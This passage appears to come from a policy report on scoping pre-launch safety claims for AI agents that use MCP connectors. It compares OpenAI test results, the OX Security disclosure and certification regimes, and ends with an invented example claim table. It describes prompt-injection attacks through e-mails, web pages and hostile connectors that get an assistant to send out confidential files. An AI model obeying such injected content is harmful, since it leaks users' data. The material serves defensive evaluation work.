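- On 6 October, OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced a kit with which outside developers could build apps for ChatGPT. Business, Enterprise and Education customers got a preview of apps on 13 November.
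- On 17 December, OpenAI began accepting third-party apps for its directory. VentureBeat reported that the company would review each one before listing it.
- By October 2026, users no longer needed developer mode to add a custom server.

These were changes to ChatGPT as a whole, but they also seem to apply to the product described in the July card. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, lists MCP support through custom connectors.

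OpenAI published new tests during this period, mostly when it released a new model. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 on known injection attacks against connectors, but only 0.910 on a harder test of search and function-calling. Two months later, OpenAI retired both tests, calling them saturated. That seems a strange description of the harder test, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, failed it 9% of the time and the Astra card gives no newer score that would explain it.

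The Astra card adds a misuse test in which the model can act through connected plugins. In late September, OpenAI also added results for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work across e-mail, Slack and other services. In each of 100 test sessions, a dot received 500 simulated e-mails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Because the attacks in a session all went to the same agent, it's safer to count 100 sessions than 16,600 independent trials. This gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of sessions with a successful attack, compared with about 0.02% per attack if every attack were independent.

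The dots test is much closer to ordinary office use than the browser tests of 2025, but it covers only e-mails from strangers. OpenAI has published no separate result for a hostile custom server.

### Testable or useful

The July 2025 launch shows the appeal of a narrow claim. OpenAI could test every connector, disable what it considered risky and tell readers what it had left out. Outsiders can also refute a narrow claim with a single counterexample, whereas a developer can explain away a counterexample to a vague one.

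A claim about first-party tools may not describe the product people use. About 60% of active users of DeepSeek's Harness had made or installed a plug-in, so a first-party claim about that application would leave out most of them. A narrow claim can also give a developer the wrong incentive. If its own payment tool fails a test, the developer can delete the tool, let a partner's connector make the payments and publish a passing result without making the customer's money any safer.

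A broad claim covers how people actually use agents, and making one forces the developer to think about tools it has never seen. But there is little evidence to support such a claim, since none of the five public suites tested agents on held-out servers. An unsupported claim is worse than none, because a customer who reads that an agent is "safe with any MCP server" may connect a server they would otherwise have avoided.

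A developer could show this trade-off by publishing the share of sessions that the claim covers. The host can calculate this share from which connectors are on in each session. If only 30% of sessions use first-party tools alone, for example, customers can judge how useful a first-party result is to them.

### How other fields limit their claims

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer defines exactly what the laboratory will evaluate, including the product's version, its settings and any assumptions about its surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy. The certificate applies only to this evaluated configuration.

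An evaluated configuration can be too narrow to be useful to most buyers. In 1995, under an earlier American scheme, Windows NT 3.5 received a security rating for use on a computer with no network connection. The rating was accurate, but most companies were buying the system to use on a network.

The comparison with agents fails because a remote connector can change while the customer is using it, whereas a certified firewall stays the same until someone updates it. Even with fixed software, buyers sometimes have to choose between the certified version and a newer one with a security fix.

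Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. In 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. Outside those conditions, the car asks the driver to take over, and it stops if the driver doesn't respond.

A car's response to leaving its operating domain is a good model for what an agent should do when a user adds a custom connector. The office assistant could treat the new connector as taking it outside its domain and open the kind of restricted session that the Rule of Two calls for. But a car can detect rain, whereas the host can't detect that a connector's owner has changed the code behind it. The operator of a hostile server will also try to make it look like an approved one.

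Medical devices offer the closest parallel to a conditions-based claim. People with diabetes may combine a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller from different companies. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set conditions for sensors that work with other makers' devices. One condition is that the maker must show, with 95% confidence, that more than 87% of readings over the sensor's whole range are within 20% of a blood measurement. A controller's designer can then assume this accuracy from any approved sensor, although the makers still have to check that particular devices communicate properly.

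The FDA can do this because a sensor returns a number and a known company is legally responsible for it. An MCP server can return any text, and its author may be anonymous. The approach would carry over best to tools with very restricted replies, such as a delivery time in days, and worst to a mail connector, which is useful because it returns whatever people wrote.

### Who is responsible for a custom connector?

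OpenAI's help page tells customers to make sure "all technical, usage and policy checks pass" before deploying a custom app. Customers are also responsible for deciding whether an app suits their organisation, even if it is in the registry and OpenAI has reviewed it. Anthropic's *Third party connectors with remote MCP* warns that custom connectors connect to "unverified services". It advises users to connect only to organisations they trust, check the permissions a server requests and watch for unexpected changes in how its tools behave. On Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, any user can add a server by entering its address.

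There are good reasons for this arrangement. The customer chooses the server, may know the colleague who wrote it, and can decide not to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI can't inspect a private server inside someone's company. But a person on a free plan can't realistically inspect a server either, because a remote server's code is hidden from its users. The advice to "monitor for changes" is reasonable for a security team but nearly useless for someone who wants help with a supplier list.

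A dispute in April 2026 raised the same question about MCP itself. OX Security had found, as described earlier, that some applications run any command a user supplies for starting a local server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, OX asked Anthropic to change the protocol. OX said Anthropic declined on the grounds that the behaviour was by design, that MCP's way of starting local servers was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the commands they pass to it.

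OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them couldn't each be expected to find the same problem. As ITPro reported, Anthropic then updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection, but left the responsibility with developers.

Anthropic is right that a feature for starting programs has to run commands, and an application that accepts those commands from strangers makes a serious mistake. But OX presents evidence that many applications made this mistake. It made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and estimated that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable, a figure for exposure rather than actual attacks. When that many developers misuse a shared component, changing the default is probably less work than correcting them one by one.

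A contract can make the customer responsible for a custom connector, but it doesn't make the connector safer or provide evidence that it is safe. A pre-launch claim should state who is supposed to check each assumption and whether they have the means to. If neither the developer nor the customer can check an assumption, the claim should list it as unchecked.

### What the EU code and SB 53 require

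The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Four of its provisions concern tools:

- Developers have to consider a model's access to tools as a possible source of risk.
- Evaluations have to match the expected context of use, including equivalent access to tools. This covers integrations that the developer is planning, and known integrations of similar models unless the developer can rule out a similar use.
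- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would stop holding.
- The developer has to update the report if something seriously undermines that justification. The code's examples include access to additional tools and material changes in how other systems integrate the model. For a company's most capable models, updates are generally due at least every six months.

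A developer whose users can add any MCP server would struggle to argue that it can rule out the well-known ones. However, the code doesn't require a test of every connector, and it covers large-scale risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, not smaller harms such as a leaked price list.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no specific requirement on tools or integrations. Before or when a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law leaves each large developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially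 modified", so a company could add thousands of connectors and reasonably conclude that it had not substantially modified the model.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That gives developers a legal reason to word some claims carefully. Both sets of rules apply to companies that develop the models, so a small company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model may not be covered. Its customers would have to rely on their contracts and on ordinary law against misleading advertising.

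### A claim for the office assistant

The office assistant's developer could combine several forms of claim and give each its own evidence. All the results below are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This claim covers Office Assistant 1.0 with the model, instructions and filters of 15 January 2027. It covers the browser, the code tool and up to three of the 40 directory connectors at once, with the tool definitions recorded that day. In our pilot, 62% of sessions stayed within this scope. |
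| Attacks through content | We drew 300 of the 10,700 possible sets of connectors at random. In each set, an adaptive attacker who controlled one e-mail, file or web page had ten attempts to make the assistant send out a confidential file. None succeeded. With 95% confidence, this attacker would succeed in fewer than about 1% of sets. |
| Hostile connectors | An outside company made hostile versions of 60 servers that we hadn't used in training or tuning. With ten attempts on each, it obtained a confidential file through three of them. With 95% confidence, the rate for similar servers is below 13%. These tests ran without the rule in the next row. |
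| All connectors, including custom ones | The host doesn't send files labelled confidential to custom connectors. It made the right decision in all 20 combinations of label and recipient. |
| Misuse | With its default tools, the assistant refused 94% of harmful requests to compile personal records. With an added record-search tool, it refused 80% and completed 13%. We don't claim that refusals prevent misuse by users who add tools. |
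| Exclusions | False information from a connector; what an operator does with data it was allowed to receive; files with the wrong label; text that employees paste into the chat; payments through the browser; MCP servers on an employee's own computer. |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier after any of the events listed below. |

The row on hostile connectors will worry a marketing department because it lists three attacks that worked. It also explains to customers why the confidentiality rule matters. A customer who saw only the rule might assume the model resists hostile servers by itself, and might then label files carelessly.

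Each rate comes with the attacker, the goal and the number of attempts, because the same agent could have a very different rate under other conditions. Such rates measure successful attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted about OpenAI's figures. The probability of a real breach also depends on how many attackers try, which the developer doesn't know.

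The scope row states that the claim covers 62% of the pilot's sessions, so readers can see how much use falls outside it. In the other 38%, only the confidentiality rule covers custom connectors. Employees should see this limit on the screen where they add a custom connector, because few people will read the claim itself.

### When to test again

| Event | Effect on the claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
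| A new class of tool, such as the first payment connector | The new tool stays outside the scope | The inventory, the hostile-tool tests and the misuse tests for that class |
| A changed tool definition | The host keeps the old definition, or switches the tool off, until the tests are done | Attacks on a sample of sets that include the connector |
| A new model, or new instructions or filters | Every rate in the claim lapses | All tests that involve the model |
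| An incident within the scope | The developer withdraws the affected row | A test that reproduces the incident, then a new random sample after the fix |

Changed definitions will be the most common event, affecting about three connectors a week if the directory changes as fast as those PromptArmor tracked. Each connector belongs to 781 of the 10,700 sets. If the developer tests a random 60 of those 781 sets and no attack succeeds, it can put an upper bound of about 5% on the share that fail. Three changed connectors a week would mean testing 180 sets, which is manageable with automated tests.

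The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, such as new code behind an unchanged definition. The choice of three months is a judgement. At PromptArmor's rate, about 60% of the connectors would have changed visibly within twelve weeks, so by then a customer would have little reason to trust results from January, even if no single change had caused concern.

A retest can sometimes build on earlier tests. When OpenAI put Astra into dots, the model was the same but the software around it was new. OpenAI reran selected tests and compared the two setups. The misuse safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both setups. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots, compared with 85% in the earlier setup. OpenAI also wrote new tests for what had changed, including one in which a user withdraws a permission halfway through a task.

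OpenAI published those results as a dated appendix to the Astra card, so readers can see which product each test covered. Its 2025 documents are less clear. OpenAI now marks its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. The system card from the same day has no such notice, so readers must work out which of its results still apply.
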